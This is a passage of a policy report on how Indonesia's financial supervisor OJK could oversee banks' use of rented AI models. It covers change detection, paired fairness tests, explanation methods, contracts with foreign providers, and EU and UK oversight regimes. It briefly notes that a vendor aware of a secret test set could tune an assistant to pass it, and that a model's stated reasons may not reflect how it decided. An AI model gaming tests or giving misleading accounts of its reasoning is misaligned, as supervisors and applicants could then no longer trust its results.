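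Disclosure practices don't show how often models change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Six providers accounted for 36 of them, at rates of 0.8 to 2.2 changes per service per year.

One check for changes to a model sends it the single letter "x" and asks for one token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary a little between requests, but if their averages move by more than the usual variation, something has changed. In laboratory trials, the method often detected changes as small as a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking the model 100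 algebra questions every hour.

Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that detects changes from the model's answers alone. It searches for inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, so that even a tiny change to the model alters which one it favours. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method that uses only answers.

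A bank could run either check, and OJK could require it to report any alarm. An alarm would show only that something had changed. Someone would have to run the batik seller's application through the model again to find out whether she would now get a different answer.

### Testing the assistant from outside

The simplest test is for the bank to rerun a fixed set of past applications after every announced update and every alarm. Suppose the set contains 400 applications. The bank runs it twice on launch day to measure how often the unchanged model gives different answers to the same application. If 3% of recommendations differ between those two runs and 9% differ after an update, the update has almost certainly changed how the assistant treats applicants. The specialist can then read the 36 applications whose recommendations changed and judge whether the new answers are better.

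Some of the 400 applications have to stay secret, because a vendor that knows them all can adjust the assistant to handle them well without changing how it handles any others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions for the same reason, but admit that this would only reduce the problem.

Rerunning a fixed set shows whether an assistant has changed, but an unchanged assistant can still be unfair. To test for unfairness, OJK would use paired applications. It would copy the batik seller's file and change her home from Pekalongan to a poor district of Papua, keeping her income, statements and loan amount the same. It would do this for many applicants and count the pairs in which the assistant's decisions differ. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which it approves only the Pekalongan version, and *c* the number in which it approves only the Papua version. With *n* pairs, the gap in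 approval rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Audits of AI in hiring use the same method, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of CVs for each model to test for racial bias.

OJK would need far fewer pairs to find a large gap. Call the gap *d*, and let *s* be the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. In *n* pairs, *b* − *c* will be about *nd*. Even for a perfectly fair assistant, *b* − *c* will vary by chance, typically by about √(*ns*). For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, *nd* must be about 2.8 times that chance variation. This gives

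*n* ≈ 7.85 × *s* / *d*²

| Gap in approval rates | Pairs needed if 10% of pairs get different answers | Pairs needed if 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 310 | 630 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 1 percentage point | 7,850 | 15,700 |

OJK won't know *s* in advance, but a trial with 200 pairs would give a rough figure. Testing an assistant that answers erratically takes more pairs because its *s* is higher, which is another reason to measure how often it contradicts itself.

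A specialist who tested only 300 pairs would probably find a five-point gap but would miss a two-point gap about four times in five. If 50,000 people from poorer districts applied each year, a two-point gap would mean 1,000 extra refusals. At the GPT-4.1 prices above, running 1,960 pairs would cost about $50 if each application took 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Most of the cost is staff time spent making sure that the altered files are still believable. For example, an altered file that showed a shop in Papua receiving daily payments from customers in Pekalongan would not give a fair comparison.

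Testing many traits at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. If OJK checked ten traits separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a fair assistant would fail at least one check about 40% of the time. The specialist would have to apply a stricter threshold to each trait, or repeat any failed check on new files before accusing the bank.

### What paired tests have found

The closest published test to this one is *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which used 8,373 American mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023. Four small open models assessed each application twice, once with details of the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and once with details of a mostly white neighbourhood with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly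 more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. The fourth model, from Mistral, showed almost no gap.

Adding instructions against bias did not reliably reduce the gap, and sometimes widened it. One version told the models that the neighbourhood's make-up must not influence the decision. But the prompts also stated the neighbourhood's minority share as a number, which few lenders would want in a loan assistant. An OJK examiner who found such a field in a bank's prompt could have the bank delete it, which is a surer remedy than telling the model to ignore it. The models were also much smaller than those a bank would probably rent, so the gap may be a different size in a bank's model.

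A test with a subtler cue had a different result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only in the name. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the applicants' race or sex did. Tonneau and colleagues found, across 14.8 million prompts, that different cues for the same group changed a model's answers in ways that only partly overlapped.

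So for OJK, a clean result covers only the trait, cue and question format tested. The batik seller's address might still make a difference even if her name does not. The specialist should also test the assistant in the form the bank uses, because a model may behave differently when it ranks ten applicants than when it judges one.

### Indonesian and regional languages

These lending tests used American applicants, so Indonesia would have to choose its own traits to test. District, sex, and names that suggest a religion or ethnic group are obvious candidates. Language is another, because the assistant reads what applicants write. Earlier research cited in the pain-management study found that models made racist decisions from dialect alone, and that the prose of CVs still revealed people's identities after researchers removed identifying details.

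OJK could ask the batik seller, or someone playing her, to write the same request in formal Indonesian, in the Indonesian she uses with customers, and in Javanese. Other applicants could do the same in Sundanese or Buginese. Native speakers should write the letters, because machine translation tends to be tidier than what people write and would hide the problem.

The specialist should record misreadings separately from unfair recommendations. If the assistant gets the loan amount wrong when reading a Javanese letter, the bank can have staff check the amount or ask applicants to enter it on a form. If it reads the letter correctly and still recommends refusal more often, the bank has a worse problem. The number of pairs in the table applies to each language, so a test in five languages that looks for two-point gaps would need about 10,000 pairs. OJK could start with a few hundred pairs per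 language and look only for large gaps.

Developers publish few tests in Indonesia's languages, so Indonesian supervisors whose staff speak them can learn things about a model that its maker may not know.

Outside tests can also check a provider's claims about its model. Ren and colleagues describe HindsightBench, a study that gave models monthly economic figures with the dates shown, hidden or shifted, to find out how recent their knowledge was. Without needing the weights, the study found that the 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their makers had stated.

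### Why the assistant's reasons are weak evidence

Suppose the assistant recommends refusing the batik seller a loan and cites "irregular income and a short trading history". The explanation is clear and sounds like a loan officer's, and the bank can put it in a letter, but it may have little to do with why the model recommended refusal.

A language model generates its reasons as it does the rest of its text, one token at a time, based on what is likely to come next. It can easily produce a plausible reason for refusing a small trader, whatever led to the refusal. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can improve the answer. But Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that these steps do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

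Banks also use separate techniques to explain models after the fact. One of the most common, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a result. An insurer might use it to tell a driver that 40% of the effect on a premium came from driving history, 30% from vehicle type and 20% from location. Another technique, LIME, changes the inputs slightly and fits a simpler model to the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several weaknesses. The explanation may not match what the model did, a small change to the input can change the explanation greatly, and there is no agreed way to check whether an explanation is correct. These techniques also work best on models with few inputs, whereas the loan assistant reads a letter and six months of transactions.

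Researchers at the companies that develop models can examine their inner workings more closely. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention work at Anthropic that partly traced the steps by which one of its models turned a prompt into an answer. This kind of work requires access to the model's weights, which neither the bank nor OJK has.

In their mortgage test, Agarwal and colleagues found that when a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version, although the applicant's finances were identical. Even the Mistral model, whose decisions hardly differed between versions, did this. An applicant who receives three reasons instead of two has more to fix before applying again, so a bank could treat people unequally even if its approval rates were equal. The models' reasons also matched poorly with those the original lenders had recorded.

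Ren and colleagues rank evidence as an auditor would. They put an agent's own account at the bottom, with management's statements about itself, and rank logs, repeat runs and records from outside the firm higher. The specialist can still test the assistant's reasons. If the assistant says it refused because of irregular income, the specialist can even out the income in the file, leave the rest alone and run it again. If the assistant still refuses over several runs, irregular income was at least not decisive.

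The Bank for International Settlements is developing methods and benchmarks that supervisors can use to form their own opinion of a bank's explanations of its models. Bénédicte Nolens and Jack Lee of its Innovation Hub describe this work, Project Noor, in the Cambridge report. Supervisors and banks at the project's workshops said that they lacked a common "supervisory language" and that explanation methods were not standardised. The project is not intended to set standards, and banks would remain responsible for explaining their models.

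Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could sometimes accept a model that is hard to explain if it clearly performs better than a simpler one and the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to stop the model quickly. They argue that a ban could deprive customers of better services and banks of better risk management. Their argument is reasonable for fraud detection, where a better model prevents losses and a wrong alarm is usually easy to reverse. It is weaker for a Rp50 million loan. The bank could use the foreign model only to extract figures from the batik seller's statements, and enter them in a simple scorecard. OJK could check the figures against the statements and read the scorecard's rules directly. The bank might lose some accuracy, but it could tell the batik seller the real reason it turned her down.

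### If the bank downloads the model instead

Some developers release their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. If the bank ran such an open-weight model on its own computers, several of OJK's difficulties would disappear. The model would change only when the bank changed it. The bank and OJK could each compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and confirm in September that the model was the one they had tested in March. Customers' data could stay in Indonesia. OJK could also run its own copy. Agarwal and colleagues ran all four of their models on a single graphics processor and completed 267,936 evaluations.

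Open weights also let researchers compare a model's behaviour with what happens inside it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with matching finances but names associated with either Black or white Americans. As its title suggests, a model can give fair answers while being biased internally. An outside test would miss that bias until a new prompt brought it out.

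Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that even when a model is open, it remains hard to predict how it will behave or where its limits are. Developers often release the weights without the training data, so OJK still couldn't find out what the model had learned about Indonesian traders. The bank would also have to secure, update and run the model itself, and it might have nobody to call when something went wrong. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, points out that firms often use pre-trained models without any formal contract with the developer (*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, 2025).

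Much of the benefit also disappears if the bank rents an open model from a hosting company, because the model can then change like any other. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models. This doesn't prove that open models change more often, because the method only works on models that return probabilities, and open models are more likely to do so. Hosts may also compress the same model differently to save money. Only one of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosed how it compressed its models.

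The bank's choice between open and closed models depends partly on quality. In October 2025 the Board noted that six of the top 25 models on a popular ranking were open, but that closed models generally performed better and had more users. Reading account statements and filling in a scorecard probably doesn't require the best model. The cost of hardware and engineers is a bigger obstacle for a mid-sized bank, which may reasonably prefer to pay a provider monthly.

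### How little supervisors collect

Most supervisors would not know that the loan assistant existed. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed roughly 120 authorities on the data they collect about AI. It found that 24% collected data on firms' adoption of AI, another 34% planned to within two years, and 43% had no plans to. Fewer collected data on specific risks.

| Subject of the data | Authorities that collect it now |
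|---|---|
| AI adoption by firms | 24% |
| Dependence on third parties and concentration | 18% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% |
| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% |
| Discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias | 5% |
| AI-driven market correlations | 5% |

The figures combine rich and poor countries. Half of the regulators in the same survey ranked bias among the top five risks of AI in finance, but only six of the 114 that answered the question on bias data collect any. Since most firms don't monitor their own models for bias, a supervisor that asked for this data would often receive none.

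The Financial Stability Board's survey in early 2025 found that a large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, which looks more encouraging than the Cambridge survey's results. The Board received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The two surveys probably differ because the Board's members are mostly large economies with well-resourced authorities, while the Cambridge survey reached many smaller ones. The Board also counted research based on public data, a looser standard than collecting data from firms.

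Even these authorities have large gaps in their information. They rely mainly on surveys of firms, most of which are voluntary. Fewer than half collect data every year, and none does so more often, so a model that changes twice a year could go through two versions between surveys. The Board found little sign that authorities had examined in depth how easily firms could replace one AI service with another, and the few that assess which services are critical tend to rely on the firms' own judgement. The surveys generally leave out the AI providers, many of which are outside financial supervision.

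Supervisors can still use regular surveys to track how much firms rely on outside AI providers, without testing any models. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British firms about AI in 2022 and 2024. Between the two surveys, the share of AI uses supplied by third parties rose from 17% to 33%, and the three most-used model providers rose from 18% to 44% of all the providers that firms named. One authority told the Board that it had achieved a very high response rate to a voluntary survey by keeping the questions simple, an approach that should appeal to supervisors with few staff.

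Few authorities in the Board's survey collect anything on whether AI makes firms act alike, and the Board says that no direct measure exists yet. It suggests counting how many firms use each of the main models. It also cites a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. A supervisor could try the same with credit. If OJK had daily approval figures from every bank, it could see which banks' approvals slowed on the day an AI provider had an outage, and so which banks depended on that provider.

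A supervisor also has to word its questions carefully. The Board found that some firms report an outside model they have adapted as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. If OJK asked banks how many third-party AI systems they used for lending, the bank in Jakarta could honestly answer none, because its own staff built the loan assistant.

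## What power does a supervisor have over a foreign AI provider?

OJK licenses the Jakarta bank but not the American company that supplies the model for the bank's loan assistant, so it has to make its demands through the contract between them. It tells the bank which terms to include, and the bank asks the provider to accept them. If the provider refuses, OJK can punish only the bank. This is the usual legal position of a financial supervisor, in rich countries as well as poor ones. How much power it gives OJK depends on what the contract must contain and on whether a large provider would sign it for a small customer.

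### What Indonesian banks must agree with their providers

OJK's *Penyelenggaraan Teknologi Informasi oleh Bank Umum* (2022), the binding rule on how commercial banks run their information technology, allows banks to hire outside providers if the banks can supervise the work. In the contract, the provider must commit to sending the bank regular results of IT audits by an independent auditor and to reporting critical incidents. It needs the bank's written consent before subcontracting any work. It must also be willing to let OJK examine the service.

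OJK followed with detailed rules in *Penyelenggaraan Teknologi Informasi oleh Bank Umum* (2026), in force since 1 March. The rules list 16 items for every bank's standard contract with providers, including technical documents, who is responsible for later risks, and what happens if OJK orders the bank to stop using the service. Banks must also bring existing contracts into line, though the rules set no deadline. They define a provider as any outside party that supplies software, hardware or technical support over a period, so that the bank comes to depend on it. A company that rents a foundation model to a bank seems to fit, although the bank could argue that a short trial creates no dependence.

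OJK's strongest power is to end a bank's relationship with a provider. If a provider makes supervision difficult, or looks likely to, OJK can order the bank to drop it before the contract expires or forbid the bank to hire it at all. OJK doesn't have to show that any customer lost money. A laboratory that refused to answer an examiner's questions might well count as making supervision difficult.

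The bank must then leave without disrupting its business, following an exit plan that it has tested or simulated. Much of this is cheap for the loan assistant. The bank can rent or download a second model and run it on the 400 past applications it already uses to detect updates. If the two models disagree on 60 of them, loan officers can read those 60 before the bank needs to switch.

A bank without the required contract first receives a written reprimand from OJK. If it still doesn't comply, OJK can stop it from launching new products, suspend part of its business or lower its governance rating. None of these penalties applies to the provider.

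### Would a large provider sign?

Suppose the bank pays $100,000 a year for the model. A provider with thousands of such customers will write one set of terms for all of them, because negotiating each contract separately could cost more than the account earns. The bank will probably get those standard terms and little else. The table's entries for the main terms are judgements based on this reasoning, not records of actual negotiations.

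| Term that OJK requires | Likely result for a mid-sized bank |
|---|---|
| Independent IT audits | The provider's standard report, mostly about security and reliability |
| Notice of critical incidents | Notice of outages and data breaches, but probably not of changes in the model's behaviour |
| Consent to subcontractors | A published list, and the right to leave if the bank objects |
| Technical documents | The public product documentation |
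| Early exit if OJK orders it | Easy with a monthly subscription, harder with a discounted long contract |
| Access for OJK's examiners | A refusal, or access to documents but not to staff or systems |

Access for examiners is the hardest contract term to win, and it may be worth less than it seems. The clause covers the service the provider gives the bank, so OJK could reasonably ask for records of the bank's own requests or the date of the last update. It is much less clear that OJK could ask how the laboratory trained the model, because the training took place before the bank was a customer. An examiner might inspect excellent security procedures in California and still not find out why the model recommended refusing the batik seller.

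The bank may get better terms if it buys the same model through a large cloud company. These companies sell to banks in many countries, and European and British supervisors now oversee some of them directly, so they have reason to offer special terms to regulated customers. But a cloud company can give OJK access only to its own service, not to a laboratory's training records.

A bank that buys from a software vendor in Jakarta faces a different problem, because a vendor eager for the sale may agree to all 16 items, including those that only the laboratory could fulfil. An examiner who read only that contract would miss the gap. The 2026 rules require the bank to make sure that subcontractors have adequate standards, so the examiner should also ask to see the vendor's contract with the laboratory.

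OJK lets banks apply the required terms according to the type and complexity of the service and how much losing it would harm them. An examiner could therefore accept standard terms for a tool that drafts staff emails and insist on more for a chatbot that moves money. But a bank could also use this flexibility as an excuse to sign whatever the provider sends.

OJK would have little bargaining power over a foreign AI provider even if it negotiated for all the banks at once. If each of the 93 banks in its survey spent $100,000 a year with one provider, the total would be $9.3 million, which a provider with billions in revenue could give up. A threatened ban would worry the banks more than the provider. OJK has a better chance with requests that many supervisors make in similar words, such as notice before a model changes, because the provider can meet them once for everybody.

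### Where the model may run

Under the 2022 regulation, banks must keep their electronic systems in data centres in Indonesia. A bank needs a permit to place a system abroad, and only six kinds of system normally qualify. Five of them mostly concern banks in international groups, such as a bank that manages its risks jointly with a head office abroad. The sixth is internal management systems, which have no direct connection with customer service or the bank's operations. OJK's examples include payroll, internal audit and knowledge-management tools, including those that use AI.

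A bank could therefore apply to use a foreign-hosted assistant that helps staff find the right internal policy. The loan assistant and the money-moving chatbot serve customers, so they don't seem to qualify.

The effect of the location rule depends on what counts as placing a system abroad. The regulation defines an electronic system broadly, as devices and procedures that process or analyse electronic information, among other functions, and this covers what the American model does with the batik seller's letter. The bank could still argue that its system is in Jakarta and only sends questions to a foreign service. If OJK rejects that argument, a domestic bank cannot send its customers' loan files to a model abroad. It would have to find a provider that runs the model in Indonesia, or download a model and run it itself. If OJK accepts the argument, the rule has little effect on rented AI.

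Even if a system qualifies, the bank must submit a letter from the foreign authority that supervises the provider, stating that the authority does not object to OJK examining the provider. If the provider is the bank's parent in Singapore, the parent's supervisor can write the letter, but an AI laboratory in California has no financial supervisor to write one. OJK has three months to decide on a complete application, and the bank has six months after approval to start.

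The permit is in one respect a better tool than the audit clause, because OJK can refuse it before launch. OJK can also ask a bank to move a system back to Indonesia later if hosting it abroad might weaken supervision. But knowing where a model is hosted tells OJK little about how it will behave, because a model can change without notice as easily in a Jakarta data centre as in Virginia.

### A few providers for many firms

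The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 76% of the firms it surveyed worldwide used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. These shares add up to 183%, so the average firm uses nearly two of the four providers. But a firm that uses two providers can't necessarily switch between them, because it may use OpenAI for its loan assistant and Google for staff emails without ever having tested one in place of the other. About 63% of the firms had internal workflows built on outside models, and the three largest cloud companies serve more than 80% of the firms.

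Supervisors are also customers of AI providers. In the same survey, 65% of regulators built on outside models and 48% used OpenAI's, so a long outage could slow examiners as well as the banks they are trying to help.

Concentration worried 43% of regulators but only 28% of firms. Both answers are reasonable. A bank that loses its fraud screening for a day counts its own losses and angry customers. It has no reason to count the extra harm caused by 30 other banks losing theirs on the same day, which only the supervisor is responsible for.

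OJK's public concern has been more with banks' parent companies than with foreign AI providers. *OJK Soroti Ketergantungan Infrastruktur Teknologi Informasi Bank Digital* (Putri, 2026) reports Dian Ediana Rae's concern about many digital banks' dependence on outside IT infrastructure, mainly that of their parent companies. Dian said on 9 September that such a bank can have less freedom to develop its technology when its parent has other priorities, and that cyberattacks and frauds at banks often came through outside parties connected to them.

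OJK can deal with a bank's parent company much more easily than with an AI laboratory. It vets the owners of banks, and a parent that has invested in a licence has a lot to lose by antagonising the authority that granted it. A bank can also build or rent its own infrastructure to replace its parent's, whereas no mid-sized bank can train its own foundation model. But a digital bank that leaves its parent's servers may well move to one of the big three cloud companies, and would then depend on a company OJK can't influence.

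### Who answers for harm

In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators wanted the regulated financial firm to bear primary responsibility when AI causes harm, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of AI vendors. The most common choice among firms (35%) and vendors (39%) was to decide case by case. About a fifth of firms and a quarter of vendors favoured shared accountability, compared with 9% of regulators.

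Under Indonesian rules, the bank remains responsible to the supervisor for processing a payment even when a provider does the work. This makes sense because the bank chose the model, set the transfer limit and knows the customer, and it is the only party involved that OJK can order to pay.

The objection to making the bank pay first is that it cannot inspect or repair the model. Suppose a faulty update makes the chatbot misdirect Rp20 billion, and the contract limits the provider's liability to the year's fees of about Rp1.8 billion. The bank repays its customers and bears the remaining loss of about Rp18.2 billion. The bank could have reduced the loss by setting a lower transfer limit, which is an argument for making it pay first. But if the bank always pays nearly everything, the provider has little financial reason to check how its updates affect bank chatbots.

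It would be better for the bank to repay the customer at once and then recover what it can from the provider. Deciding fault case by case may be fairer to the two companies, but the customer has to wait for the money while they argue. OJK's rules require the contract to divide responsibility for certain later risks, but they leave the terms to a negotiation in which the bank has little bargaining power.

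### The European and British alternative

The European Union and the United Kingdom have given financial supervisors direct powers over some providers. Both regimes address operational resilience, the ability to keep services running through failures and attacks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) puts the three European Supervisory Authorities, the EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, in charge of overseeing critical technology providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they chose the first group, starting from registers in which each financial firm records its contracts for technology services. The list they published on 18 November 2025 has 19 companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), including large cloud providers, data-centre operators, network companies and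 makers of specialist financial software.

These companies face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections by joint teams from the EU and national authorities, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The overseers can recommend changes and fine a provider that refuses to cooperate with an inspection. If a provider ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make their banks suspend or end the service, a power OJK already has.

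DORA may also give regulators only limited control over foreign cloud providers, even though its third-party list includes some EU subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). The first annual report under DORA, published in June 2026, attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That is a large share, but supervisors who concentrate on providers would miss most failures.

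DORA's oversight does not yet cover the specialist AI laboratories. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that regulators signalled at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that the Act could eventually extend to them. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) links this possibility to financial firms' growing dependence on outside technology.

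Britain took longer to list the providers it would supervise. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could threaten financial stability, according to HM Treasury (2024). The government announced a plan in 2022, and Parliament passed the law in 2023. Regulators made the rules in November 2024, and the first four companies came under them on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names them as entities of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

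British regulators can make rules for companies designated as critical third parties, demand information from them and take enforcement action, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The companies must also submit a yearly self-assessment, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked in January for the major AI providers and cloud companies to come under the regime by the end of 2026. The July list of designated companies included no specialist AI laboratory.

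| | Indonesia | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers under direct oversight | None | 19 | 4 |
| Specialist AI laboratories among them | None | None | None |
| Supervisors' powers over the provider | Only what the bank's contract allows | Inspect, require reports, recommend changes | Make rules, demand information, enforce |
| Financial firm still responsible for its provider risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

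Even if both regimes were extended to OpenAI and Anthropic, the rules would help mainly with outages and attacks. The British powers apply only to the systemic services a provider sells to the financial sector, and regulators would check whether those services keep running. To find out whether a model refuses more loans in one district than in another, supervisors would still have to go through the bank and run their own tests.

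### Could Indonesia copy them?

Overseeing foreign AI providers would take fewer staff than one might expect. PayTechLaw puts the EU's oversight team at about 30 people, or 1.6 for each provider. At that rate, OJK would need six or seven people to oversee four providers. The true number would be higher, because national authorities also lend people to the European teams, but it would be of the same order as the eight AI specialists OJK would need for yearly reviews at the banks.

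OJK, Indonesia's financial regulator, claims authority over all of a bank's IT work, including work done by a provider. But it can penalise only the bank, and it is unclear whether Indonesian banking law reaches a provider abroad. Indonesia would probably need new legislation to fine a foreign provider, and a way to collect the money. Even with a large financial centre to bargain with, Britain took five years to go from its first warning to its first designation of a provider.

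The main difference is what the provider would lose by leaving. A cloud company that left the EU would give up a huge market, so it accepts inspections. An AI lab that received the same demand from Indonesian regulators might stop selling to the country's banks, losing perhaps a few million dollars a year. Brazil and India could push harder because their markets are larger, while smaller African countries would have almost no leverage.

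OJK could copy the EU's register of contracts now, because it requires power only over banks. If every bank listed its AI providers, the service each one supports and the subcontractors behind it, OJK would know which provider's failure would do the most damage. DORA also lets providers apply to join its list of critical providers. OJK could offer a voluntary version, in which a laboratory answers one set of questions for the whole market and the banks that use its services get quicker permits. A laboratory with no interest in Indonesian banks would ignore the offer, but one that wanted their business might find it easier than answering 93 separate questionnaires.

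OJK could also seek an agreement with the existing overseers. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators have signed a memorandum with the European authorities on overseeing critical providers. Under a similar agreement, OJK could ask what the Europeans had found at a cloud company that Indonesian banks also use, though it should expect summaries rather than full files. The European teams examine services to European firms, so they might never find a weakness in a data centre that serves only Southeast Asia.

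### If the service stops

No contract clause can make a provider keep selling. The provider may retire a model, raise its price or decide that a country isn't worth the legal trouble. Its government may also forbid it to export the service. European regulators also worry about this dependence. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, and lists geopolitical vulnerability among the risks.

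Indonesian rules treat this partly as country risk, meaning conditions abroad that affect a provider's ability to deliver. Banks must consider it when they assess a provider, and must have a tested plan for ending a service early. They must also tell OJK within three working days of learning that a provider's service has been disrupted. That deadline may be reasonable when a provider is heading for bankruptcy, but if fraud screening stopped on a Friday evening, OJK would need a telephone call the same night.

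A bank can work out in advance whether it has enough staff to cope without a rented model. Suppose the model screens 100,000 transfers a day, and simple rules take over when it is unavailable. If the rules hold back 2% of transfers for a person to check, and one employee can check 100 a day, the bank needs 20 people. If cruder rules hold back 10%, it needs 100. With only 15 trained people, the bank would have to let some suspicious transfers through or keep honest customers waiting.

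A second provider helps if the first has an outage or goes bankrupt, but not necessarily if a government intervenes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, so one export order from Washington could stop all three from serving a foreign bank. A Chinese provider would be a backup in that case, but would carry its own political risks. An open-weight model that the bank had already downloaded would keep working whatever either government decided.

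OJK needs to judge these plans together. If 40 banks depend on one provider and all name the same company as their fallback, that company may not have the capacity to take them all on in the same hour. OJK would see this from the register of contracts if it also asked banks to name their fallback. It could then ask the largest banks to keep a downloaded model ready.

### Models that no Indonesian bank rents

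Anthropic's Mythos model, whose disclosures the Cambridge report took as a warning about cyberattacks, raises the separate question of whether OJK can examine a model that no Indonesian bank rents. An audit clause gives OJK grounds to examine a service that a bank buys. Without a bank contract, OJK has no such clause to use, even if the model's skill at finding software flaws matters to every bank in the country. It can ask the developer to let it study the model, but it has no legal right to insist, so the developer decides, subject to its own government's requirements.

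With access to the model, a bank could search its own software for weak points before criminals found them, and an authority could learn which kinds of attack to expect and warn the most exposed banks. For both, the benefit is greatest before similar models become widely available. Some rich countries have public bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, that test new models by agreement with the laboratories. A financial supervisor in a country without such a body would have to build both the skills and the relationship with the laboratories.

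Even the authorities with direct powers over providers have focused mainly on their own financial sector. In August 2026 the three European authorities issued a joint statement on cyber risks from advanced AI models, calling for stronger governance, greater resilience and more consistent supervision (Cyprus Mail, *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector*, 2026). OJK can ask the same of Indonesian banks without anyone's permission.

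Indonesian banks would also benefit from others' access to strong AI models. Many of them run the same operating systems and databases as banks in New York, so if the makers of that software use a strong model to find and fix flaws, Indonesian banks can get the fixes too. The fixes help only if banks install them quickly, which OJK can check from the banks' update records. They don't cover code that banks and local vendors wrote themselves. OJK could ask banks to search that code for flaws with the best model they can lawfully use, starting with the software that moves money.

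## What have Indonesia and other emerging markets asked of their firms?

Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, has asked a great deal of banks that use AI, but mostly as advice. Its main text is a guidance document of about 240 pages, launched in Indonesian and English on 29 April 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banks* (2025), OJK's launch announcement, calls the document a "minimal benchmark" for the banking sector. As guidance, the document carries no penalty of its own, so OJK can punish a bank only under the older regulations on technology, governance and audit that it builds on.

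### Scope and principles

OJK names advanced AI systems in both the announcement and the foreword of its guidance, *Tata Kelola Kecerdasan Artifisial Perbankan Indonesia*. It also describes agentic AI, which it calls the third wave after predictive and generative AI. The small-business loan assistant, the chatbot that moves money, and a traditional credit-scoring model are therefore all in scope.

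The longest of the seven chapters, at 64 pages, compares how other countries regulate AI, while the chapter on principles takes 16 pages. Elsewhere OJK lists the principles that several countries and institutions have adopted, which include fairness, transparency, security, accountability, privacy and human oversight. Bankers are unlikely to object to these principles, but most examiners could not check them as written.

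One audit method that OJK describes, VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables), tries to solve this problem by breaking a value into smaller questions until someone can rate what they see. For the loan assistant, "transparency" might become "do refused applicants learn that a model took part?" and then "does the refusal letter mention it?" An examiner can answer that last question by reading twenty letters.

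OJK treats an AI system as a kind of information technology, so the existing rules on IT, digital services and directors' duties already apply to it. So do the rules on the "three lines of defence", which are the business units, the risk and compliance staff, and the internal auditors. This means OJK doesn't have to wait for a new regulation. The drawback is that ordinary IT rules suit software that changes only when the bank changes it.

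OJK's guidance is not a regulation, although it uses the word "must" throughout. Some of the duties it lists are backed by law. Banks must keep an audit trail of their AI activities, for which OJK cites Article 53 of its 2022 regulation on banks' IT, and an inventory of how they process personal data, which the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 requires. An inventory of AI models would be more useful to a supervisor, but the guidance includes it only as something banks should consider when planning.

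An examiner could work around that gap by checking the bank's record of personal-data processing. The loan assistant should appear there even if the bank's list of models omits it, because it reads the batik seller's letter and account statements. A model that forecasts how much cash the branches need might appear in neither the record nor the list.

### What directors and risk staff should do

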